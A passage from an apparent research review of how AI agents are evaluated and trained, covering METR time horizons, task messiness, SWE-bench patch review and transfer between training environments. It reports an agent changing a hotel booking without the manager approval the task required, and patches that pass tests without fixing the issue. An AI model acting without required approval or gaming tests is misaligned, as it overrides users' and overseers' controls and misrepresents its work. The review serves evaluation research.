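The suite has 170 tasks. A person needs at most 30 seconds for 66 of them, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, from the HCAST collection, take between a minute and 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the person works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a program to do it. The last seven, from the RE-Bench collection, are research problems that count as eight hours each.

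METR had people attempt most of the tasks. On the longer ones, they were professionals with about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

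Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's "50% time horizon", $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

The paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gives enough numbers for an example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. So its odds of success were 4 to 1 on 15-minute tasks and 1 to 1 on tasks about four times as long. With natural logarithms this makes $\beta$ almost exactly 1, and the formula shrinks to

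$$p \approx \frac{59}{59 + t}$$

with $t$ in minutes.

| Length for a person | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 59 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 66% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Kwa and colleagues also fitted a straight line to success rates averaged over all the models. It is $y = -0.07x + 0.66$, where $x$ is the logarithm of human time, and it accounts for 83% of the variation. (They don't give the base of the logarithm, so the 0.07 can't be converted into a loss per doubling of length.)

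### Sixteen features of messy work

Two contractors and a researcher marked which of 16 features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of those features it has.

Some of the features are operating conditions, such as an environment that changes in important ways even if the agent does nothing, or a need to coordinate with others in real time. Another is the risk of an irreversible mistake, which a task has if a fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work. A task also gets a point for unclear feedback if the agent has no ready way to check its answer.

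Other features are closer to what earlier sections called difficulty. A task gets a point if the agent has to gather information it couldn't have known beforehand, or if an unusual constraint makes the task much harder. It also gets a point if it comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified, which is partly a matter of domain realism. The score therefore doesn't isolate realism, and agents may do worse on high-scoring tasks partly because those tasks are more demanding.

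To separate messiness from length, Kwa and colleagues took the success rate on each task and subtracted the rate predicted from its length. On HCAST tasks, the remainder fell by 8.1 percentage points for each additional point of messiness. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in this remainder.

We can combine the two results by assuming that the success rate on tasks of average messiness, about 3 points, matches the rate predicted from their length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would then solve about 50% of 59-minute tasks with a messiness score of 3, and about 26% (50 − 3 × 8.1) of those with a score of 6. By the formula above, it would also solve about 26% of tasks of average messiness that take a person a little under three hours, so three extra messy features would lower its success rate about as much as tripling the task's length.

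This is a rough guide, because the slope comes from results averaged over models, not from Claude alone. It also can't apply to every task, since a four-hour task with a predicted success rate of 20% can't lose 24 points. The paper also measures the remainder inconsistently. An appendix divides it by the predicted rate, which would make the loss 8.1% of the prediction. The messier task would then have a success rate of 38%, the rate predicted for a task a little over an hour and a half long.

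Models improved as fast on messy tasks as on cleaner ones, though they did worse on the messy ones throughout. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier half.

This applies only to moderate mess. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Very few tasks penalize a single mistake, and most of the environments change only when the agent acts, so an agent that would miss every deadline in Gaia2 could do well here.

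### A messier task that was easier for the agent

Long tasks also tended to be messy, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores, so the estimated effect of messiness depends on getting the effect of length right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily outside that range. If an analysis uses the wrong curve for length, its estimate for messiness could include part of the error.

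METR picked features that it expected to trouble the models of the time. Kwa and colleagues warn that this choice may exaggerate how much messiness hurts performance and make the score less useful for much later models.

In one case, METR made a messier version of a single task instead of comparing different tasks. In the original, the agent had to search a set of folders to find out how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". In the messier version, the folders had random numbers for names, the files had names like "final", and the question no longer mentioned the report. People took longer on the messier version (53 minutes, up from 24), but OpenAI's o1 model succeeded more often (50% of the time, up from 34%).

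The report was actually called the "ARA report". Given the original question, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly and found the right file more often. The change removed a misleading clue as well as adding mess, so it is not a clean test of either. It does show that human time can be a poor guide to what a change will do to an agent. (Misleading tool names did similar harm in AgentRobustBench.)

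Human time also depends on who does the task. When METR tested real issues from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and no model completed it in 30 runs. The contractors' times matched the models' results better than the maintainers' times did, probably because the models didn't know the code either.

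### Later models and tasks that need judgment

Horizons have grown since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about twelve times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. METR (2026), in a note on its modeling assumptions, reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

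In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

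So models still have trouble with messy work, even as they have improved at coding. The cause is less clear, because designing a good test requires judgment and gives the designer little feedback, but is also difficult in itself. A comparison with equally long design tasks that have a clear measure of success would help separate the effects of messiness and difficulty.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

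Programs that score coding tasks usually do so by running tests, but a project's maintainers also have to maintain the code they accept. METR compared the two standards in a March 2026 post (METR, 2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

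The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

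Sometimes the maintainers objected to the style, or to code that ignored the project's standards. In other cases the patch passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the issue. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) found the same kind of problem on 18 larger tasks from two projects. The agents' code often worked but wasn't usable as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality.

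This comparison is relevant to the choice between realism and difficulty because only the standard for success changes, while the agent, the task and the working conditions stay the same. A builder could add timeouts to the environment or choose much harder issues, and the tests would still miss badly written code. An agent trained on those tests would have no incentive to write better code.

METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this is weak evidence because the difference was much smaller, and not statistically significant, among models that were the best available at release.

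### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent fails about half the tasks at its 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so even moderate reliability required much easier tasks.

Tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something about the task itself must explain the consistent failures, so more consistent behavior would help only on the tasks with mixed results. These differences are one likely reason that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does better on four-hour tasks than it would if it ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work. With that constant risk, its success rate would halve with each additional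 59 minutes and be about 6% on four-hour tasks, whereas the fitted curve gives 20%.

Microsoft's ThinkingBox measures consistency with 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, and checks the records the agent leaves behind. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes tests of 18 models, with 20 attempts at each task. It reports that models solved far more tasks at least once than they solved every time.

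Training can make an agent more consistent. In one example from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveler wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking to a different room, which requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, it left the booking alone in all 20. The number of tasks it passed on every attempt rose from 38 (7%) to 107 (21%).

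Inconsistency also appears without tools, long tasks or bad conditions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, not agents, on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

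Random errors alone would explain most of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The single-try scores also aren't typical of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries.

Still, small errors matter more to an agent that must be right many times in one task. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. An agent that works from screenshots, like the phone agents in AndroidReality, could therefore fail a long task by misreading one screen, even if it planned well.

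## Training on a puzzle and on lifelike worlds: a comparison of four environments

Most of the evidence so far comes from testing agents, not from training them. A developer who wants an agent to do well at work it has never practiced must choose which simulated worlds to train it in. The main evidence against choosing lifelike worlds comes from *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, in which Liu and colleagues at Meta compared a box-pushing puzzle with three worlds that are more lifelike. They found that domain realism didn't explain how well training transferred.

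The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. Each run used GRPO for 150 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. The scores are averages over the versions saved between steps 105 and 150 in three runs with different random seeds.

### The four environments

All four environments are text-based. At each step, the agent reads a description of the current state, writes out its reasoning and picks one action.

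WebShop simulates a shopping site. In the paper's example, the agent has to find a tuxedo shirt in size small for under $30, and the state is a page of ten search results with names and prices. The agent clicks the first result, a linen shirt, although it has just ruled that shirt out in its reasoning.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target on a six-by-six grid. The state lists the position of every object, as in "Box at (3, 3)", and the actions are up, down, left and right. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. In the example, the agent moves right and hits a wall.

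ALFWorld simulates a household. In one example, the agent is in a kitchen and has to find two knives and put them in a drawer. The state lists the cabinets, drawers and appliances, along with every valid command, such as "go to cabinet 1". The agent decides to start with drawer 5.

SciWorld uses similar commands but is set in a laboratory, with more tools and longer procedures. In the example, the agent must find out whether "unknown substance B" conducts electricity, then put it in a blue box if it does and an orange one if it doesn't. The room contains a battery, wires, light bulbs and a switch. The agent turns on the switch, though the description shows no circuit.

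Llama almost always failed at WebShop and SciWorld, so it had no skill there to lose. The team prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its score there to 34.4%. The other first learned to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with a smaller number of a model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Only this second model performed well enough in SciWorld to be used in all four comparisons.

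### What the agents kept and lost

These are the success rates for the model that started with demonstrations:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

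And for the model that started without them:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| ALFWorld | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| WebShop | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% |

Training in one environment lowered 16 of the 18 scores in the others and raised the remaining two by 1.5 points or less. Training on Sokoban damaged the agent's housework and shopping skills less than some other training did, but it didn't teach the agent those skills. The largest losses were in the second table, on WebShop, which the model had only just learned.

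Liu and colleagues rank the training environments on each test and add up the ranks. For the model that had seen demonstrations, SciWorld comes first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. The ranking compares environments on partly different tests, because no environment counts on its own. For Sokoban and ALFWorld, the only shared tests are WebShop and SciWorld. Sokoban training was ahead by 3.5 points on WebShop and 3.0 on SciWorld in the first table, and level on WebShop in the second. The scores come without margins of error. (Another table in the paper gives much lower WebShop scores after ALFWorld training, 17.8% and 10.8%, which would widen Sokoban's lead. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

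ALFWorld training also improved the agent more in the environment it trained in, by 60.6 points compared with 35.7 for Sokoban. Perhaps an agent that learns more in one environment forgets more of everything else. To test this, the team continued the Sokoban training to 300 steps, which raised the gain to 68.4 points. The WebShop score was then 36.9%, still well above the 30.5% from ALFWorld training. But the SciWorld score had dropped to 9.7%, about the same as ALFWorld's 10.0%. The paper's abstract uses SciWorld as its example of Sokoban's advantage over ALFWorld, but the SciWorld advantage disappeared with longer training.

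ALFWorld's household setting still gave the agent no advantage over an abstract puzzle. But the results don't show that puzzles are better than lifelike worlds, because the best training environment in the first table was SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The model may also have started with an advantage in SciWorld and had less left to change, because SciWorld supplied 19 of every 23 examples in the demonstrations.

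Two choices unrelated to the environment made a bigger difference. When the team turned off the agent's written reasoning, the agent scored 1.0% on WebShop after training in ALFWorld, instead of 30.5%. In ALFWorld itself, one of the two models did slightly better without reasoning (77.0%, up from 73.0%), so testing only there would not have revealed the damage. Demonstrations also mattered. Sokoban training cut the WebShop score by 56% in the model without demonstrations and by 11% in the model with them. But demonstrations protected only the environments they included. WebShop training barely affected the Sokoban score of the model without demonstrations, but cut the score of the model with them by 36%.

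### Two measures that might explain the ranking

Liu and colleagues propose that the amount of information in an environment's states and its planning complexity matter more than its subject. They measure information as the average length of a state in characters, and planning complexity as the average number of steps in an attempt. They cut off attempts at 50 steps and count every failure as 50. Both averages come from 128 attempts per environment by the model that had seen demonstrations.

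| Environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Rank for keeping other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

Neither column alone reproduces the ranking. WebShop has long states but short attempts, and ALFWorld has the reverse, so the team proposes that an environment needs both long states and long attempts. With only four environments, many other pairs of properties would fit the ranking equally well, and the team calls this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

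The measures are also cruder than their names suggest. In the Sokoban example, the object positions take up about 400 characters. Most of the 3,114 characters must therefore be instructions and rules, which are the same at every step, plus a repeat of an earlier position. The length also depends on the format, even though changing the format wouldn't make the puzzle any harder or easier for a person. Earlier work showed the board as a compact grid of symbols, but Llama learned little from that version, so the team wrote out coordinates instead.

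The number of steps mostly reflects how often the model fails. If a share $p$ of attempts succeed in $L$ steps on average, the measure is

$$pL + 50(1 - p).$$

If the success rates in those 128 attempts matched the starting scores in the first table, then for Sokoban 44.0 = 0.141 × $L$ + 50 × 0.859, which makes $L$ about 7. The same calculation gives about 13 for ALFWorld. These figures are rough, since a small change in $p$ changes $L$ a lot, but they suggest that Sokoban scores high on "planning complexity" because the model rarely solves it, not because its solutions are long.

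### Adding text that has nothing to do with the task

The length of a state is easy to change, so Liu and colleagues ran a matched comparison in which they trained the agents again with irrelevant text added to the states, without changing the goals, actions or rewards. In ALFWorld, the text described extra objects, such as a greasy bowl near the sink. In WebShop, it consisted of advertisements, useless product details and unsuitable products. In Sokoban, it listed things the player could never reach, such as a broken crate beyond the wall.

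To choose how much text to add, they suggest increasing the amount until the agent's score in its own training environment drops noticeably. Too little text may have no effect in other environments, and too much makes the task hard to learn. The table gives the amounts they used, in tokens, and the agents' average score in the other environments.

| Trained in | Demonstrations first? | Added text | Attempts with added text | Original states | Longer states | Change |
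|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | No | 300 tokens | 100% | 14.6% | 17.5% | +20% |
| WebShop | No | 30 tokens | 100% | 11.8% | 14.4% | +22% |
| Sokoban | No | 80 tokens | 100% | 17.8% | 23.0% | +30% |
| ALFWorld | Yes | 200 tokens | 50% | 16.8% | 17.9% | +7% |
| WebShop | Yes | 40 tokens | 50% | 13.3% | 17.7% | +33% |
| Sokoban | Yes | 80 tokens | 50% | 22.3% | 23.6% | +6% |

The paper reports larger gains for the first three rows (33%, 36% and 43%), but these don't match its own scores. The corrected gains are all still positive. Of the 15 individual scores behind the averages, 11 rose, three fell and one stayed the same. Four of the 11 rose by seven points or more, and the rest by three or less. The added text mostly reduced forgetting, since 14 of the 15 scores remained below those of the starting model. The exception was the ALFWorld score after WebShop training, which the added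 text raised from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the starting model's 21.9%. A product page in that training had only about one extra advertisement and one useless detail.

The added text is a disturbance because it doesn't change the correct outcome. Gaia2's stray emails and StressWeb's cluttered page code are similar disturbances. So the study is evidence against making lifelike subject matter a goal of training, but it supports training under noisy conditions. The noise didn't have to be lifelike, and neither did the random colors in domain randomization.

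It is less clear that the amount of information is what helped, because irrelevant text both makes a state longer and gives the agent practice at ignoring things. Adding the same number of tokens of useful or repeated text would separate the two effects. The team did not vary planning complexity, because that would have meant changing the tasks, so the evidence for that half of their explanation is still only a correlation.

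### Why a task can be too hard to learn from

If difficult environments preserve more skill, a builder might conclude that harder is always better. GRPO sets a limit, because a group teaches nothing about success if all its rollouts succeed or all fail. Suppose the agent solves a task with probability $p$, independently on each of $G$ rollouts. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that the group carries a signal is what remains:

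$$P(\text{signal}) = 1 - p^G - (1 - p)^G$$

With eight rollouts per group and 16 groups per step, as in this study, that gives:

| Success probability | Groups with a signal | Useful groups per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 57% | 9.1 |
| 50% | 99% | 15.9 |
| 90% | 57% | 9.1 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 1.2 |

Very easy tasks waste as much effort as very hard ones. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the same formula to define a useful range of 20% to 80% success, in which at least 83.2% of groups carry a signal. Tasks in real collections often fall outside this range. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gave a small model eight tries at each of 37,970 math problems. On 51.4% of the problems, the model either succeeded on all eight tries or failed on all eight.

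The formula helps explain why the model struggled on SciWorld. Reinforcement learning alone left its score near zero even after long training, and the team had to show it expert demonstrations first. But the low average is only part of the explanation. Without demonstrations, the model scored 3.1%. If every task had that chance of success, 22% of groups, or three or four per step, would provide a learning signal, and the agent should learn something.

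What matters is how the successes are spread. If the model always solved 3.1% of the tasks and never solved the others, no group would carry a signal at all. In general, because the formula is a concave function of $p$, any variation between tasks lowers the share of useful groups below what the average suggests. WebShop also started near zero, yet 20 steps of reinforcement learning took it to 34.4%. Its rare successes may have fallen on more of the tasks, though the paper doesn't report how they were spread. (The team also charged a small penalty for invalid actions, so a group of failures could still teach an agent to write valid commands. That wouldn't teach it how to finish an experiment.)

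Builders can partly get around the limit by using larger groups. At a 1% success rate, going from 8 rollouts to 64 raises the chance of a signal from about 8% to 47%. Koyluoglu's method needs no extra rollouts during training. It predicts which problems will give mixed results and trains the model mostly on those. This raised a model's accuracy from 37.5% to 42.9%, compared with 41.6% when problems were picked at random. But the method can't help with a task that the model never solves, because choosing tasks differently doesn't create a signal at $p = 0$.

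Demonstrations can raise $p$ above zero, as they did in SciWorld, but training a model on them for too long can undermine later reinforcement learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes an overtrained model whose success rate fell to 2% during reinforcement learning, at which point about 85% of its groups provided no signal.

So the useful level of difficulty depends on both the agent and the conditions, and it changes as the agent improves. A timeout or a vague request lowers $p$, as a longer task does. Combining a hard task with realistic faults can therefore push it out of the useful range, even if the difficulty or the faults alone would have been fine. This is one reason to increase noise gradually.

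### Other puzzles and other grid worlds

Training on Sokoban had mixed results in later work. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on one of three puzzles and then tested it in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows averages over three runs. In the rows marked "scored moves", a puzzle-solving program also rated each move by how much closer it brought the agent to a solution.

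| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 18.8% |
| Sokoban, GRPO | 31.5% | 20.4% |
| Rush Hour, GRPO | 27.9% | 18.0% |
| Minesweeper, GRPO | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Sokoban, scored moves | 38.4% | 23.2% |
| Rush Hour, scored moves | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Minesweeper, scored moves | 33.9% | 25.1% |

Training on Sokoban with plain GRPO helped slightly, but training on the other two puzzles did harm, so difficulty alone isn't enough to make a puzzle useful for training. Minesweeper illustrates how a puzzle can be too difficult for plain GRPO. The model solved only 4.5% of the boards before training and 9.7% after, and its ALFWorld score fell by about eight points. When a program scored each move, the model could learn even from games it lost. It then solved 44.7% of the boards and also improved in both of the other environments. Wang and colleagues didn't train an agent in a lifelike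 world for comparison, so their results are better evidence about the training signal than about realism.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* did include lifelike environments, and its results partly contradict those of Liu and colleagues. It trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in five environments. Scores in environments the model had not trained in rose by an average of 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly saw losses. Training in ALFWorld, which Liu and colleagues ranked worst, raised the 7B model's scores in other environments by an average of 3.1 points. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, was worst for that model. It lowered scores in other environments by 3.2 points and cut the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%.

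The researchers blame BabyAI's list of valid actions, which appears at every step and which the agent came to rely on. Their version of ALFWorld has no such list, but the version that Liu and colleagues used does. This difference might explain why training on ALFWorld worked well in one study and badly in the other, though the models and starting points also differed, and nobody has tested the explanation. If it is right, the list mattered more than how lifelike the setting was.

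Abstract training can carry over to more practical tasks. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model in generated environments based on abstract mechanisms. Afterwards, the model's score for travel plans rose from 0.700 to 0.794, and its average result in a simulated storefront was 3.4 times that of the untrained model, over five runs each. But training on games doesn't reliably transfer even to other games. In *Gym-V* (2026), which trains models on visual tasks, transfer between games with many turns was rare and sometimes negative. The worst cases in the paper's wider tests came from agents that had learned a default strategy and kept using it where it was wrong.

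### Training in simulated workplaces

ALFWorld is only slightly lifelike, since it has kitchen objects but no people, deadlines or policies. The best case for realism comes from environments that imitate a job in detail. Surge AI, which sells such environments, has published two studies of them.

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated support desk for a seller of computer parts, with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. They trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks from this environment. The model then improved on tests from outside it, rising from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail tasks of *τ²-Bench* and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, whose tasks range from grading assignments to managing servers.

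The researchers credit the quality, diversity and realism of the environment. Their experiment can't separate the effects of these features because it tested them all together. The support desk has a lifelike subject, but it also has awkward conditions, such as conflicting timestamps and search results that stop at ten without warning. Its tasks are also hard, and experts wrote detailed criteria for partial credit. The paper leaves a comparison with simpler versions of the environment to future work.

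In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between less similar kinds of work. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks, which involved documents, spreadsheets and calendars but no programming. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. After training, the model also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before.

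The limit on difficulty applies here too. The untrained model rarely finished an office task, so it first imitated 3,000 good attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. During reinforcement learning it then earned credit for each criterion it met, so eight failed attempts could receive eight different scores. But the published results compare only the untrained model with the fully trained one, so some of the gain in programming may come from imitating Kimi. Ritchie and colleagues also ran the training only once and did not compare it with the same amount of practice on programming or puzzles. They hypothesize that the transfer comes from the structure of long tasks, such as chains of dependent steps. This is closer to Liu and colleagues' explanation than to an argument for realism.

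Training in cheaper, automatically generated workplaces also helps. *AgentMercury* (2026) reports gains of 0.2 to 5.9 points in eight kinds of office work after training on generated business scenarios. *Rufus-Air* (2026) started with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments and kept about 2,000, in part by removing those that the model always or never solved. Training on the remaining tasks raised the model's score on the *τ²-Bench* retail tasks by 9.8 points, more than the 7.4 points from training on Surge's detailed support desk. This shows that a gain of that size is possible without a hand-built replica, but not that the synthetic tasks were better, because the models and starting scores differ.

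In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a search agent learned more from a simulator than from a live search engine. A language model generated the simulator's replies to the agent's actions, and the builders could plant misleading search results. The agent trained in this simulator scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one trained with the live engine. The live engine was more realistic, but it rarely produced the situations that exposed the agent's weaknesses. The simulator's gains shrank without a detailed description of the starting state.

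All these tests took place in benchmarks, so they don't show how the agents would do in an actual office or laboratory. None of the studies changed only the subject matter, either. A study could do this with Sokoban by turning the player into a forklift, the box into a pallet and the target into a loading bay, while keeping the grid, the moves and the length of the states the same. If agents trained on the warehouse version did better at other practical work than agents trained on the original, the improvement would be due to the lifelike subject.

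## NoisyAgent and LongCat: adding noise gradually during training

A few irrelevant advertisements in WebShop's pages changed which skills an agent kept. NoisyAgent, the training method in *Learning to Act under Noise*, uses much more disruptive noise. Its simulated customers contradict themselves, and its tools fail or return wrong data. The noise increases as the agent learns to cope with it. The researchers work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and at several universities. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach in a much larger model that the company has released.

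### Noisy customers and noisy tools

Each training task starts with a cooperative simulated customer and working tools. A language model adds user noise by rewriting the customer's behavior before the conversation begins. The customer may become ambiguous about what she wants, inconsistent (her wishes change or conflict), or redundant (she mentions things unrelated to her request). Her underlying goal stays the same.

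The language model adds tool noise while the agent is working. It replaces some of the tools' results with errors, truncated replies, misleading information, or correct answers padded with useless detail.

In one noisy retail task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders. Before training, the model found both orders and got her confirmation, but then recommended desk lamps and discussed student discounts until the conversation ended. The noise-trained model processed both returns. It solved 23 retail tasks that the untrained model failed, and in 78% of them the untrained model had also gathered everything it needed but didn't act. The untrained model had no training on such tasks, so ordinary training might have fixed many of these failures too.

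### Why clean and noisy rollouts have separate averages

NoisyAgent runs each task many times, with noise in some of the rollouts. GRPO would compare every reward with the average of the whole group. NoisyAgent compares clean rollouts only with clean ones, and noisy rollouts only with noisy ones:

$$A_i^{\text{clean}} = \frac{r_i - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad A_j^{\text{noisy}} = \frac{r_j - \mu_{\text{noisy}}}{\sigma_{\text{noisy}}}$$

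Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in each group. (The method builds on GSPO, a relative of GRPO that scores rollouts in the same way.)

Suppose an agent attempts one task eight times. It succeeds in three of four clean rollouts and one of four noisy ones.

| Invented batch | Score with one average | Score with separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean successes | +1.00 each | +0.58 each |
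| One clean failure | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| One noisy success | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Three noisy failures | −1.00 each | −0.58 each |

With one average, the noisy rollouts' scores add up to −2. If the agent retried a failed call in all four, training would make retrying less likely, even though retrying was sensible and the noise caused the extra failures. With separate averages, their scores add up to zero, so training depends on what the successful noisy rollout did differently from the other three. That rollout also gets three times as much credit as a clean success.

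Separate averages also limit the damage if the noise accidentally makes a task impossible. All the noisy rollouts then fail, so the agent learns nothing from them. With a single average, it would learn to avoid whatever it did in those rollouts. But smaller groups are less likely to contain both successes and failures, which the agent needs in order to learn. If each rollout has a 25% chance of success, a group of four contains both 68% of the time, compared with 90% for a group of eight.

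The researchers didn't test separate averages on their own, so it is unknown how much they contribute.

### When to add more noise

Training starts without noise. The researchers then track the disturbance gap for each type of noise, using clean and noisy rollouts of the same tasks. When the gap falls below 5 percentage points, they make that noise more severe and add it to a larger share of the rollouts. Noisy rollouts never make up more than half.

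A weak agent can look robust under this rule, because the gap can't be larger than the clean score. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 1.75% of clean travel tasks and 0.75% of noisy ones. Noise cut its success rate by more than half, but the gap was only one percentage point. On tasks like these, the rule would increase the noise while the agent still failed nearly every clean task. Also requiring a minimum clean success rate would prevent this.

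### Results with and without noise training

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B for 100 steps, with and without noise. They tested the models on the three domains of *τ²-Bench* and on three from VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. A companion benchmark supplied noisy versions of both. These are averages over the six domains:

| | Clean | Noisy | Retention |
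|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.3% | 14.9% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean training | 28.6% | 22.1% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, noise training | 29.9% | 25.9% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 28.7% | 21.5% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B, clean training | 35.9% | 27.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, noise training | 37.7% | 32.1% | 85% |

Clean training raised both scores but hardly changed retention. Noise training raised retention by about nine points in both models. The noise-trained models also did slightly better than the clean-trained models on clean tasks in all six domains, by 0.5 to 3 points, but these 12 comparisons involve only two pairs of trained models, so the result is less convincing than it seems.

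In noisy retail tasks, the 8B model trained with noise made fewer tool calls than the one trained without it (11.4 on average, compared with 13.7) and wrote about twice as much. It therefore didn't cope with noise by trying more often. In AgentRobustBench, by contrast, training with disturbances seemed to help by making a model less likely to give up.

The researchers suggest that training with noise helps on clean tasks partly because it makes the training tasks harder. If so, harder tasks without noise might provide some of the same benefit. To find out, someone would have to train a third model on clean tasks that it solves about as often as the noisy ones.

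### How much noise is too much

The researchers also removed parts of the method and tested Qwen3-8B on delivery tasks:
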